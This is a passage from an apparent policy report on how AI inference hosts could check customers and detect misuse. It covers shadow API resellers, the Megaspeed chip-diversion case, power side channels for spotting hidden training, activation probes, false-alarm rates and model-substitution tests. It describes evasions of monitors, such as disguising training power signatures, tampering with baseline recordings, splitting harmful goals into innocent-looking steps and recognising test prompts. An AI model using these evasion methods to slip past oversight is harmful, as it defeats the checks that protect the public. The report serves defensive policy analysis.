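Some of the mismatches look like plain fraud. Two services sold "GPT-5", but its answers resembled those of a small open-weight Chinese model. Others are less clear. Two services that advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to supply the newer 2.5 version. The method was right 96 percent of the time on test services the researchers set up themselves, so few of the 11 mismatches are likely to be false alarms. But Zhang and colleagues stress that a match is evidence of which model a service uses, not proof, and they do not extend the result to the 14 services they did not test.

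Model substitution costs buyers money and also affects misuse detection. If a user of one of these services asks "GPT-5" for help with ransomware and an open-weight model answers, OpenAI never receives the request, so its classifiers cannot examine it.

The users in this study were mostly academics, many of them at Chinese institutions that could not buy access directly. Zhang and colleagues do not treat use of a shadow API as misconduct in itself. Someone who gets round a location check may only want to finish a paper, so a host can infer little about danger from the evasion alone. The sample also favours services that researchers name in public code, so it would probably miss one that catered to criminals.

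Free access can require even less identification than paid access. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines open-source tools that repackage the free access a provider offers through its website or app as a service for other programs. The researchers searched GitHub with 24 queries, screened about 5,000 projects with the help of an AI coding agent, and checked by hand every project they kept. They found 513 such projects, which drew on 64 AI services. Developers created 93 percent of the projects in 2026.

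DeepSeek, one of the laboratories that Anthropic accuses, was the most common target, with 105 projects, followed by Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. About a fifth of the routes that Hou and colleagues traced could choose among several accounts, so one user might use up many people's free allowances. Almost every provider whose terms they could read prohibited at least one of the practices involved, but those terms are unlikely to deter someone who signs up under a false name.

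The researchers notified the providers of all 64 services and reported all 513 projects to GitHub. Their figures cover the software, not how much people use it. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while ten projects held 89 percent of all stars. The search covered only public GitHub projects that supported common interfaces, so it does not show the total size of the practice. As a rough indication, Hou and colleagues cite an estimate by the payments company Stripe that 7.4 percent of customer sign-ups at AI companies showed signs of one person opening several accounts.

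An identity check on every free account would make most of these tools harder to run. It would also mean asking for identity documents from millions of people who use a free chatbot for ordinary questions, including the exiled journalist.

### Megaspeed on paper and in practice

Chip sellers deal with companies, and far fewer of them, so their identity checks should work better. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed is a test case. It bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years, according to earlier reporting cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Investigators in three countries have since asked who controlled the company and where the hardware went.

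*The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) describes how two Straits Times reporters tried to find Megaspeed's listed Singaporean owner in October 2025. The address of an investment company he owned was a shared office space, where a receptionist had no record of the company. The reporters could not establish where he was.

Singapore's police regarded Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who was then Megaspeed's chief executive, as one of the company's key controllers. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs says that police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations they were investigating, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning.

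One person can lawfully own a company that another runs, so an absent owner does not prove wrongdoing. But a supplier that relied on the company register would have found a local owner and might have stopped checking. The November rule covers control as well as ownership, and the police decided that a person at the centre of the company had misled them about who controlled it.

The authorities have published several findings about Megaspeed, but none establishes that it sent chips to China:

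| Country | What the authorities have done or found | What they have not established |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist in November 2026, citing a risk of diversion. | That a diversion took place. The government's November statement announced no charge against Megaspeed. |
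| Singapore | Police began investigating possible false declarations about servers in February 2025. They found too little evidence to show an offence by the former chief executive over those declarations. | Whether the declarations were false. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. |
| Malaysia | Police opened an inquiry into chip diversion through the country in April 2025. In November 2026 the trade ministry and customs began checking imports by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. | Whether any of those chips left Malaysia again. |

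Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and hired an American law firm to take an inventory of its chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the blacklisting rule does not state that a diversion occurred. The Malaysian police inquiry covers more than one company and is examining whether Malaysia served as a transit point and whether local proxy companies were involved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The ministry's check on Speedmatrix is narrower and began in response to allegations about that company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

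The order of events in the United States suggests that continued monitoring did more than the checks Nvidia made before selling. The US Department of Commerce opened its inquiry after it noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Nvidia says it made this decision itself (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). That may be true, but Megaspeed had long been one of its larger customers, and the sales ended only after officials had started asking about them.

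Singapore's police had much stronger powers than a host has, and could learn more than a small host's compliance officer, who works from a scanned certificate and a search engine. They interviewed Huang and held her passport for eight months. But they could not use declarations made in Singapore to establish where the servers had gone, because companies under investigation had shipped the hardware through Singapore to Malaysia without selling it locally. The police needed records from Supermicro, the American server supplier, which gave them limited cooperation. The home affairs minister had described the difficulty in March 2025, saying "we have no visibility beyond our borders", according to a Ministry of Home Affairs transcript.

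Megaspeed is not the only such case. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies, none of them Megaspeed, with fraud and related offences over server purchases. The Singapore Police Force (2026) learned only through its investigation that one of the four people controlled one of the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in November prosecutors charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers. If the courts uphold these charges, they will show that sellers of expensive hardware accepted false statements from buyers more than once.

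### Counting how many intermediaries ask

Cases like these come to light because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a typical intermediary checks its customers. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman measured this for shell companies by posing as customers and writing to company-formation agents in many countries to ask for anonymous companies. They counted how many agents asked for proof of identity. Many were willing to proceed without proper documents, although they were expected to ask for them under international standards.

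The researchers recorded how agents responded to a realistic request, which is better evidence than a survey of the agents' policies. Nobody seems to have tried this with inference hosts and their resellers. Without much difficulty, researchers could approach a few hundred of them, posing as small companies with slightly odd ownership, and record which ones asked about it and which just took the card payment. For now, claims about how well hosts know their customers rest mostly on the hosts' own accounts.

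The experiment also matters for identity checks because a host that accepts a company certificate relies on the formation agent that set the company up. If the agent never asked who the owner was, the certificate only proves that the company exists.

### Sign-up checks and linked accounts

Identity checks at sign-up keep out prohibited users who give their own names and make access harder for those who don't. They could greatly hinder the proxy networks. If each account needed a physical document and a matching selfie, and each person could verify only one account, as OpenAI requires for verification, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 cooperative people or convincing impostors. Thefts such as the one from IDScan.net make documents easier to obtain, but a live photograph is an extra obstacle.

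A network with fewer accounts would have to use each one more heavily. If the laboratories had obtained only 500 accounts, 16 million exchanges would have averaged 32,000 per account, and unusually busy accounts are much easier to notice. By limiting the number of accounts, an imperfect identity check can therefore make continuing checks more effective, even when some of the identities are false. It offers no such advantage against someone who needs only one account, such as the hospital attacker, because one borrowed passport or careless reseller is enough to get it.

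Ongoing checks on linked accounts can reveal what identity documents don't show, but usually late. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges before it published its findings. MiniMax's campaign is the only one it says it detected before the laboratory had released the model it was training. These checks also work best for providers with a lot of traffic to compare. A host with 200 customers, one of them a reseller, has few accounts to link.

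This evidence suggests that large model operators are best placed to do these checks, because they hold payment, network and usage records together. But Anthropic needed help from other companies for some of its attributions, and a small host running an open-weight model would need it even more.

The 2024 proposal for American cloud providers would have preserved useful records, but only about the direct customer. Its duty to certify foreign resellers assumes that a reseller has a compliance programme, and few of the sellers that Zhang and colleagues found could show one. Bank-style supervision has the same problem, but it suggests a rule that is easy to apply. A host can refuse any reseller that will not say who runs it. The hypothetical Singapore company could do this immediately, before learning anything about the reseller's users.

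Export controls make close checks on buyers practical, but enforcement can be slow. A supplier with a few hundred large buyers can visit sites and count machines, which no host could do for 20,000 cheap accounts. Nearly two years, and possibly more, passed between the opening of the American inquiry into Megaspeed and the blacklisting. Host states can do things suppliers cannot, such as impounding a passport, but Singapore's experience shows how much they depend on records held elsewhere.

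Opponents of compulsory checks can fairly say that determined evaders have got past existing controls, and that comparing behaviour caught some of them. But hardly anyone has tested passport checks, so the evidence doesn't show that they would fail. Opponents also have reason to be careful about how few records they want hosts to keep, because Anthropic could link the accounts only because it still had the payment details and network addresses. A host that deleted those as soon as a customer had paid would protect its users' privacy, but would be unable to recognise a banned customer who came back.

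## Whether a host can detect misuse without reading its customers' traffic

Anthropic could probably have linked many of the proxy accounts without reading any prompts. The hospital attacker, with one account and a modest number of requests, looks like any other customer until someone examines the content. Whether a host can detect such an attacker depends on how much content its software or staff can read, and some hosts can read none.

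### Reading the power cable

A firm that rents out chips does not normally inspect its customers' work, but recent studies show that outside signals such as power draw reveal a good deal about the kind of work a chip is doing. Most of these studies are about catching data centre operators who claim to be running models while secretly training one, so their classifiers separate training from inference.

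*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The data cover 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with readings taken once a second. Collecting them does not slow the chip or require access to the customer's code, so a cloud provider could do it on machines whose underlying software it controls.

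But if the owner of the chips is the suspect, they could falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Training stands out because the current dips briefly during the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's parameters. An operator can try to hide the dip, for example by updating only a small add-on to the model and running inference between updates. But the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

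*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to detect undeclared work without examples of cheating. An inspector records the current while the host runs its declared work, and a monitor then flags anything that doesn't resemble the recordings. The inspector must be sure that the host ran only its declared work during the recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It raised no alarm on the declared work either, so the inspector would have had no sign of a fault.

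With a meter on the data centre's power supply, an inspector would not need to touch the chips. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts.

| Study | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise | Main limit |
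|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43% detected | The chips' owner could falsify the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | The same for five disguises, but tampered recordings defeat it | One chip and a small model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | Up to 73% of five-minute windows missed, but at least 87% of runs caught within a day | Simulated data |

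None of these signals shows why somebody sent a prompt. The current varies with the model, the length of the text and the number of requests in progress, but chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is writing an invoice or ransomware.

Workload classification could still help enforce a duty to report training, like the one in the 2024 American proposal. It could also expose a tenant who rents chips to run a chatbot but trains a model on them. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises assuming that a cloud's many customers may all be working for one actor, who could divide a project among them. Heim and colleagues list more revealing signals, such as the training data, that a provider could collect with the customer's consent, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to consent.

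Network traffic can reveal more than power does. Many services send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal from thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on that topic without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned it.

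That method can identify the topic of a question but not the purpose behind it. A law student and a money launderer might both ask whether laundering is a crime, and the test questions were all innocent ones of that kind. Anyone on the network path can also use the technique, including the government that the exiled journalist fled. McDonald and Bar Or reported the weakness to providers, some of which have introduced partial countermeasures.

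### Software that reads everything

An inference host already has the text in its machines' memory, where software can examine it without any person seeing it. One method that takes little extra computation is a probe, a small classifier that scores how harmful an exchange appears to be. It bases the score on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates for each token.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, aimed at misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper reports a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in December 2025. A probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5 percent of them to a larger classifier. The combined system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier version. Some of the flagged requests may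 have been real misuse, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05 percent. Hired testers spent roughly 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness.

Cyber misuse is harder to classify because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. The probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages in long conversations where the model was using tools, while a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7 percent. They set the alarm threshold to flag at most 5 percent of innocent conversations. That rate would be too high for ordinary service, but it would probably be lower on normal traffic because the innocent examples were deliberately difficult.

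Running the probe on an extra chip reduced Beam's output by only 0.6 percent. Alfano and colleagues built it into vLLM and SGLang, two programs hosts commonly use to run models. A small host could therefore run this kind of monitoring, but somebody would first have to train a probe for each model the host serves.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, are abusive. If its classifier catches all 100 and wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of innocent requests, it flags about 10,000 innocent requests a day, or about 100 for each abusive one. If reviewers spent two minutes on each flagged request, they would need almost 340 hours a day.

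At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, there would still be about 50 false alarms for every true one. That ratio depends as much on the share of requests that are abusive, which nobody knows, as on the classifier. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the same effect for attacks that take over an AI agent through text it reads. One detector ranked an attack above a harmless run 88 percent of the time. When 2 percent of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1 percent, the calculated figure is about 250.

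In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out that misuse is common in test sets but rare in actual use. They recommend reporting the share of misuse a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, because that figure does not depend on how much of the test set is misuse.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the host responds. If the host refuses a request, the customer is inconvenienced but can reword it. A report to the police is much more serious, and a law that required hosts to report every flag would mainly send the authorities records of innocent people.

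A host can reduce false alarms by checking flagged requests again. If a second classifier wrongly confirmed only 1 percent of the 10,000 innocent requests, about 100 false alarms would remain, one for each abusive request. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may wrongly flag a chemistry teacher's question. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier gave different results more often than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason they combine a probe with a classifier.

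Counting alarms by account also helps, and the host needs to keep only the scores for this, not the text. An innocent customer who sends 200 requests would cause an average of 0.2 false alarms, and if the errors were independent, only about one such customer in 900 would cause three or more. A persistent attacker would quickly cause many. But the errors are not really independent, so the chemistry teacher might still reach three alarms in an afternoon.

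Account totals are of little use for a reseller without a fixed code for each user. If the hypothetical Singapore company's reseller forwards a million requests a day, the 0.1 percent rate gives 1,000 false alarms a day, all under one account.

### When the host cannot read the text

Tinfoil's sealed hardware uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory even while a program is using it. Before sending anything, the customer's device requests a signed statement from the hardware of exactly which software is running, a step called remote attestation. If the statement matches the published software, the device sends its text encrypted so that only the sealed part of the machine can decrypt it.

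When a service is sealed, nobody at the host can read a prompt, but the host may still know who pays and how much they use. Packet sizes and timing could also reveal a topic if the service does not disguise them. A duty to inspect prompts would therefore either be impossible to meet or amount to a ban on sealed services.

A business customer can still monitor use by logging what its own employees ask. An app or reseller that handles the text before it is sealed can scan it, as DuckDuckGo's contractor does with uploaded images. The host can also put a classifier inside the sealed area to refuse requests or send out a short warning without revealing the text.

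OpenAI takes a related approach with Private Safety Processing, which lets its staff see alerts but not the text. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on the underlying technology, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The talk also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Classifiers must be updated as attackers change their methods, but each new version changes the software that customers agreed to trust. Appeals are difficult because the host cannot look at the request it refused.

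Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation. A host that sells sealed inference has therefore chosen to be unable to read its customers' text. A regulator could reasonably ask that host to run a classifier inside the seal, but a firm that rents out bare chips would have to control its customer's software to do the same.

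A contract that forbids storage is a weaker restriction, because software can still check each request while the model is answering, though it cannot compare the request with earlier ones. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitors on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, typically seven. The better monitors distinguished these conversations from harmless ones quite well when they could read the whole exchange, but all of them were poor at flagging the attack at the right point. A host that discards each step after answering has even less information than these monitors had.

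### Which model is answering?

A government or customer outside the host sees only the answers, so it cannot easily tell which model produced them or whether the host has switched on the promised safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that some services appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise. Mathematical proofs of correct computation exist but are far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system needs about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a small model, and proposes a statistical test instead.

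A language model chooses a token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise and taking the highest total. The total for candidate *i* is *zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ*, where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score, *T* is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) and *gᵢ* is the noise, which is generated from a random seed. A tester who knows the seed can run the host's answer through a trusted copy of the model, recalculate the totals and see how far each chosen token's total falls below the highest.

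An honest host's token matches the tester's more than 98 percent of the time, and when it doesn't, the gap is small. If the host has compressed the model to four bits per parameter to save money, the gaps add up, and the tester can detect the compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found smaller changes harder to detect, such as a slightly higher temperature when the host and tester used different chips. If the host will not share its seed, the tester can ask for answers at temperature zero, which removes the randomness of sampling.

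Other tests need only text from the host. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models on OpenRouter trivial prompts in four languages, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to favour different answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner compared the pattern of answers with a reference. All 326,000 requests cost less than $35 in total.

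In 10 of 34 comparisons, two providers supposedly serving the same model gave answers that differed more than the answers from some pairs of different models. Bruckner doesn't treat this as proof of fraud, because a provider may have updated or openly compressed its model.

In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) send identical prompts many times to measure a model's average difference from a trusted version, then collect long answers to look for occasional large differences. The second step matters if a host uses several sets of machines and only some run an altered model. Wu and colleagues warn that a host may recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner's everyday questions are harder to recognise because a tester can keep rewording them.

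| Test | What the tester needs | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | A trusted copy of the model, and the host's seed or answers at temperature zero | Detects heavy compression within 300 tokens | Small changes when chips differ |
| Bruckner | Text, and a trusted source of the same model | Wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects 7.3% at a balanced setting | Why two versions differ |
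| Wu and colleagues | Text, and a trusted source that gives probabilities | Finds average and occasional differences | Which component changed, and whether the host meant it |

Anyone with enough hardware can keep a trusted copy of Kimi K3 as a reference, because its parameters are public. For a closed model, an outsider has to rely on the developer's own service instead.

All three tests check the model, not how customers use it. Bruckner leaves refusals out of the comparison so that changes to a model's safety layer don't affect the result. A host could switch off its abuse classifier, keep no logs and answer requests for ransomware, yet still pass all three tests if it served the right model.

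To check safeguards, a tester has to send requests that the host has promised to refuse, but the host might recognise the tester's account and treat it more strictly than others. Attestation could avoid this problem by showing that the software running on the machine includes the classifier, without revealing any customer's text. But the host would have to use suitable hardware and let someone inspect the classifier's code, and a host that is hiding misuse has little reason to agree to this.

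## Which duties can be enforced without the host state's help

Duties may still be enforceable against a host that refuses to show outsiders its software. To enforce a duty from abroad, an outsider must be able to find out whether the host complied and penalize it if it did not. Often an outsider can do only one of these. For example, a researcher who poses as a customer can establish that a host never asks for a name but cannot punish it, while a government can punish a host by blocking its chip purchases without knowing how it treats its customers.

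The competing proposals would give a host up to eight duties. In the table, "from abroad" means without help from the government of the country where the servers are located.

| Duty | Who holds the evidence | Who can check from abroad | Who can punish a breach from abroad | Enforceable from abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a banned customer | The host, and any supplier that serves the same customer | Test buyers and suppliers | Suppliers and supplier states, by ending supply | Largely |
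| Identify the customer | The host or its reseller | Test buyers, who notice whether anyone asks | Suppliers and supplier states, by ending supply | Largely |
| Find the owner | The host, company registers, the customer's staff | Suppliers and investigators, incompletely | Suppliers and supplier states, by ending supply | Partly |
| Monitor use | The host, or the cloud or developer for a closed model | The developer of a closed model; testers who send forbidden requests | The developer, by ending the contract | Partly |
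| Keep records | The host | Usually nobody, until someone needs a record | A supplier under its contract, or a state where the host has an office | Partly |
| Hand over records | The host, sometimes its foreign parent | The court that ordered it | A court with power over the host or its parent | Partly |
| Report misuse | The host | Usually nobody, since a missing report leaves no trace | A state where the host has an office or assets | Partly |
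| Admit inspectors | The host's premises | Nobody | Supplier states, but only by treating a refusal as a reason to stop supply | No |

The last column assumes the host needs something from abroad, such as chips, a closed model, a parent company's money or a dollar account. If it needs none of these, test buyers could still learn whether it asks for documents, but outsiders could do little if it didn't.

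### Refusing supply

A supplier state can refuse a chip licence without the host state's consent and without first proving an offence. It can also attach conditions to a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in January 2026 when it required Chinese buyers of certain chips to check for unauthorised remote users. A buyer that breaks such a condition may get no more chips.

Fines work best against companies with assets in the United States. In February 2026 the bureau fined Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, $252 million for exports to a company on the Entity List, the bureau's trade blacklist. Peters (2026), who heads the bureau's enforcement arm, says this was the legal maximum. Exyte Management's penalty was only $1.5 million, but its case is closer to a hub's situation because it failed to prevent transfers to blacklisted companies inside a foreign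 country.

The law caps a fine at twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters thinks this is too low to deter serious offenders. The cap under American arms-export law is about $1.2 million per transaction, and he told Congress that penalties for dual-use goods could start at four times the transaction's value, as Lokmat Times reports. It is unclear how officials would apply the cap to a host that wrongly rents out chips it already owns. They might count the price of the chips or only the rental income, which would be far smaller for a short contract.

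American prosecutors can also act when the evidence is in the United States. In March 2026 they charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through intermediary companies in South-East Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The charges are unproven, but prosecutors could bring them in New York. The seller's own orders and emails can support such a case even if no South-East Asian government shares its records.

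The quickest measure of the year imposed from abroad came in June, when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Users in other countries lost two of the strongest closed models until 1 July, and their governments had no say. The same letter to Moonshot would have had no effect, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and cannot recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

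The United States has two other ways to put pressure on hosts that buy neither American chips nor American models. The Treasury can stop American banks from dealing with a foreign firm, as it did with Huione. Freshfields points out that Americans who support certain remote-access businesses may need a licence from the Commerce Department or the Treasury, so a host could lose its American engineers or advisers.

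Washington can also put pressure on the host state. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, and it warns in the November rule that it may lower their standing in the American export-control system and blacklist the foreign companies involved. These threats can get an unwilling host state to cooperate, but its customs officers and police still have to do the work, as in Malaysia's inquiry into Speedmatrix.

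### Whether the supplier state uses its powers

Measures that need nobody else's consent work only if the supplier state is willing to use them. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the bureau had almost stopped updating the Entity List. The letter gives the number of additions in 2026 as zero in one place and four in another, but either figure is far below the 465 added in 2023. Warren also cited reports that the administration had refused to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks.

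The bureau's own figures support a more favourable account. In 2025 it added 142 entities to the list, and its civil and criminal penalties rose to about $324 million, from about $16 million in 2024. Both accounts can be right, since penalties punish past conduct and don't stop future sales as a listing does. Listings matter more for hosts, because a company in Johor with no American assets has little reason to fear an American fine. The blacklisting of Megaspeed and six related companies in November suggests the bureau has started to use the list again.

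A listing can also miss a company's affiliates. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to some companies that listed firms partly own, but two months later it suspended the extension for a year. The extension was due to return on 9 November 2026, according to Mondaq. Without it, a listed host could buy through a sister company until officials listed that one too.

Warren also objected to a change that gave G42, the Emirati company leading the 5-gigawatt campus, access to advanced chips without a licence. If G42 needs no licence, officials cannot make customer checks a condition of granting one. The November rule partly addresses this, since a Gulf data centre would still need a licence to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. But no licence is required to serve a customer from elsewhere who is planning a fraud.

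Cases can also stall inside the supplier state. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports insiders' allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies obstructed investigations, and that department investigators turned to the FBI. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. If the allegations are accurate, host states that Washington accuses of tolerating evasion can reply that US officials obstructed their own department's investigations.

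### What an inspector can see in Johor

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be and whether the buyer uses them as declared. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps. An analyst picks a suspicious shipment from trade records and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges the visit with the American embassy and the foreign government, inspects the goods and reports back. The analyst then proposes a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified, which a supervisor confirms.

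"Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused access or could not be found. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

Few officers do this work. In 2022 and 2023 the bureau had 11 abroad, with one analyst, in ten locations. Its head put the number at 12 in June 2025, when he asked for enough money to employ 30, according to Axios (2025). A congresswoman still gave the number as 11 at Peters' hearing in February 2026. Congress has since paid for more, so the number is probably rising. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reports that one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. Dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them, according to the text of a bill described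 in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

In fiscal year 2025 the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. If there were 12 of these officers, each made roughly 135 checks, or between two and three a week, as well as travelling and writing reports.

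The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compared 642 checks after shipment with more than 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024, about one check for every 14,600 exports. The bureau objected to a similar comparison in the audit on Russia, because most American exports are outside its control and many are harmless. The objection is fair, and it is stronger for AI chips, because a few hundred buyers account for most of the trade and an officer could plausibly visit every large data centre in Johor.

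The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the bureau's records. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, analysts had failed to add a Chinese company with an unsatisfactory result to the bureau's watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because their software cannot alert anyone to an overdue check.

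An officer visiting a Johor data hall can count servers and compare their serial numbers with the exporter's list, but this does not show who uses the machines remotely, which is what the November rule depends on. To learn that, the officer needs the host's contracts and usage records, which the host may not want to show. Advance notice also matters more for remote access, because a host can easily alter its customer list in a week but can hardly replace thousands of missing servers.

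A supplier state cannot force a host to admit inspectors, but it can punish a refusal. The bureau may put a company it could not check on its Unverified List, which brings closer scrutiny of the company's purchases. In practice, officials seldom used the list. None of the 29 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus in 2022 led to a listing, and only 8 of 65 did in 2023. In one case, the supposed buyer ignored the request and had no premises in Hong Kong. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up.

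A full investigation generally takes four to five years. The bureau opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus in those two years, so it had closed seven by the time of the audit. A host could buy a set of chips, recover what it paid and resell them before a case against it ended.

### Records that two states can claim

A foreign investigator can use a host's records only if the host has kept them and someone can make it produce them. Courts can usually compel a company that has an office or a parent in their country. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to disclose customer data in their control, wherever they store it. An American court can order an American company to produce records from its servers in Johor, Malaysia. If the company argued that only its Malaysian subsidiary controls them, the court would have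 to examine who can open the files.

Other states' laws can forbid what a court orders. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign order for personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty, although the company may have another lawful ground for the transfer. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving foreign courts or police, without official approval, data stored there. A company that receives an American order for such data may have to break one state's law to obey another's.

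These laws protect a hub's records less than they might seem to. A Chinese company that runs Kimi K3 in Johor stores its logs in Malaysia, so on its face Article 36 covers only copies that the company sends back to China. But if the company has no American office, an American court would have nobody to order to produce the logs.

Investigators then have to ask the host state for legal assistance. The foreign or justice ministry passes the request on, and local police or courts obtain the records under their own law. An answer usually takes months. Most large providers delete ordinary prompts after about 30 days, and some small hosts store none, so the text may be gone before anyone in the host state reads the request. Police can ask a host to preserve records in the meantime, but this only helps if they identify the host before it deletes them. Requests to the United States can stall too,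 and Singapore has complained that American agencies left its requests unanswered.

The duty to keep records is more important than the duty to hand them over. A supplier can impose record-keeping by contract, as Anthropic did when it required cloud providers to retain text from its strongest models, but it can hardly do so with a host that has downloaded its model for free. Reporting duties are also weak, because a regulator who receives no report cannot tell whether the host found nothing or never looked.

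### What remains with the host state

Only the host state's officers can conduct searches, seizures and arrests, or compel a hosting provider with no foreign office, supplier or parent company to open its customer files.

The United States has tried to secure host states' help in advance. Its recent reciprocal trade agreements require several partner countries to align with American export controls and coordinate on enforcement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its technology agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also attach security conditions to chip purchases. Such agreements are more useful than threats made after a problem arises, because officials on both sides already know whom to call. But they cover controlled goods, and an agreement on chip exports gives the Malaysian police no reason to act quickly when an American hospital wants to identify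 the person who typed a prompt.

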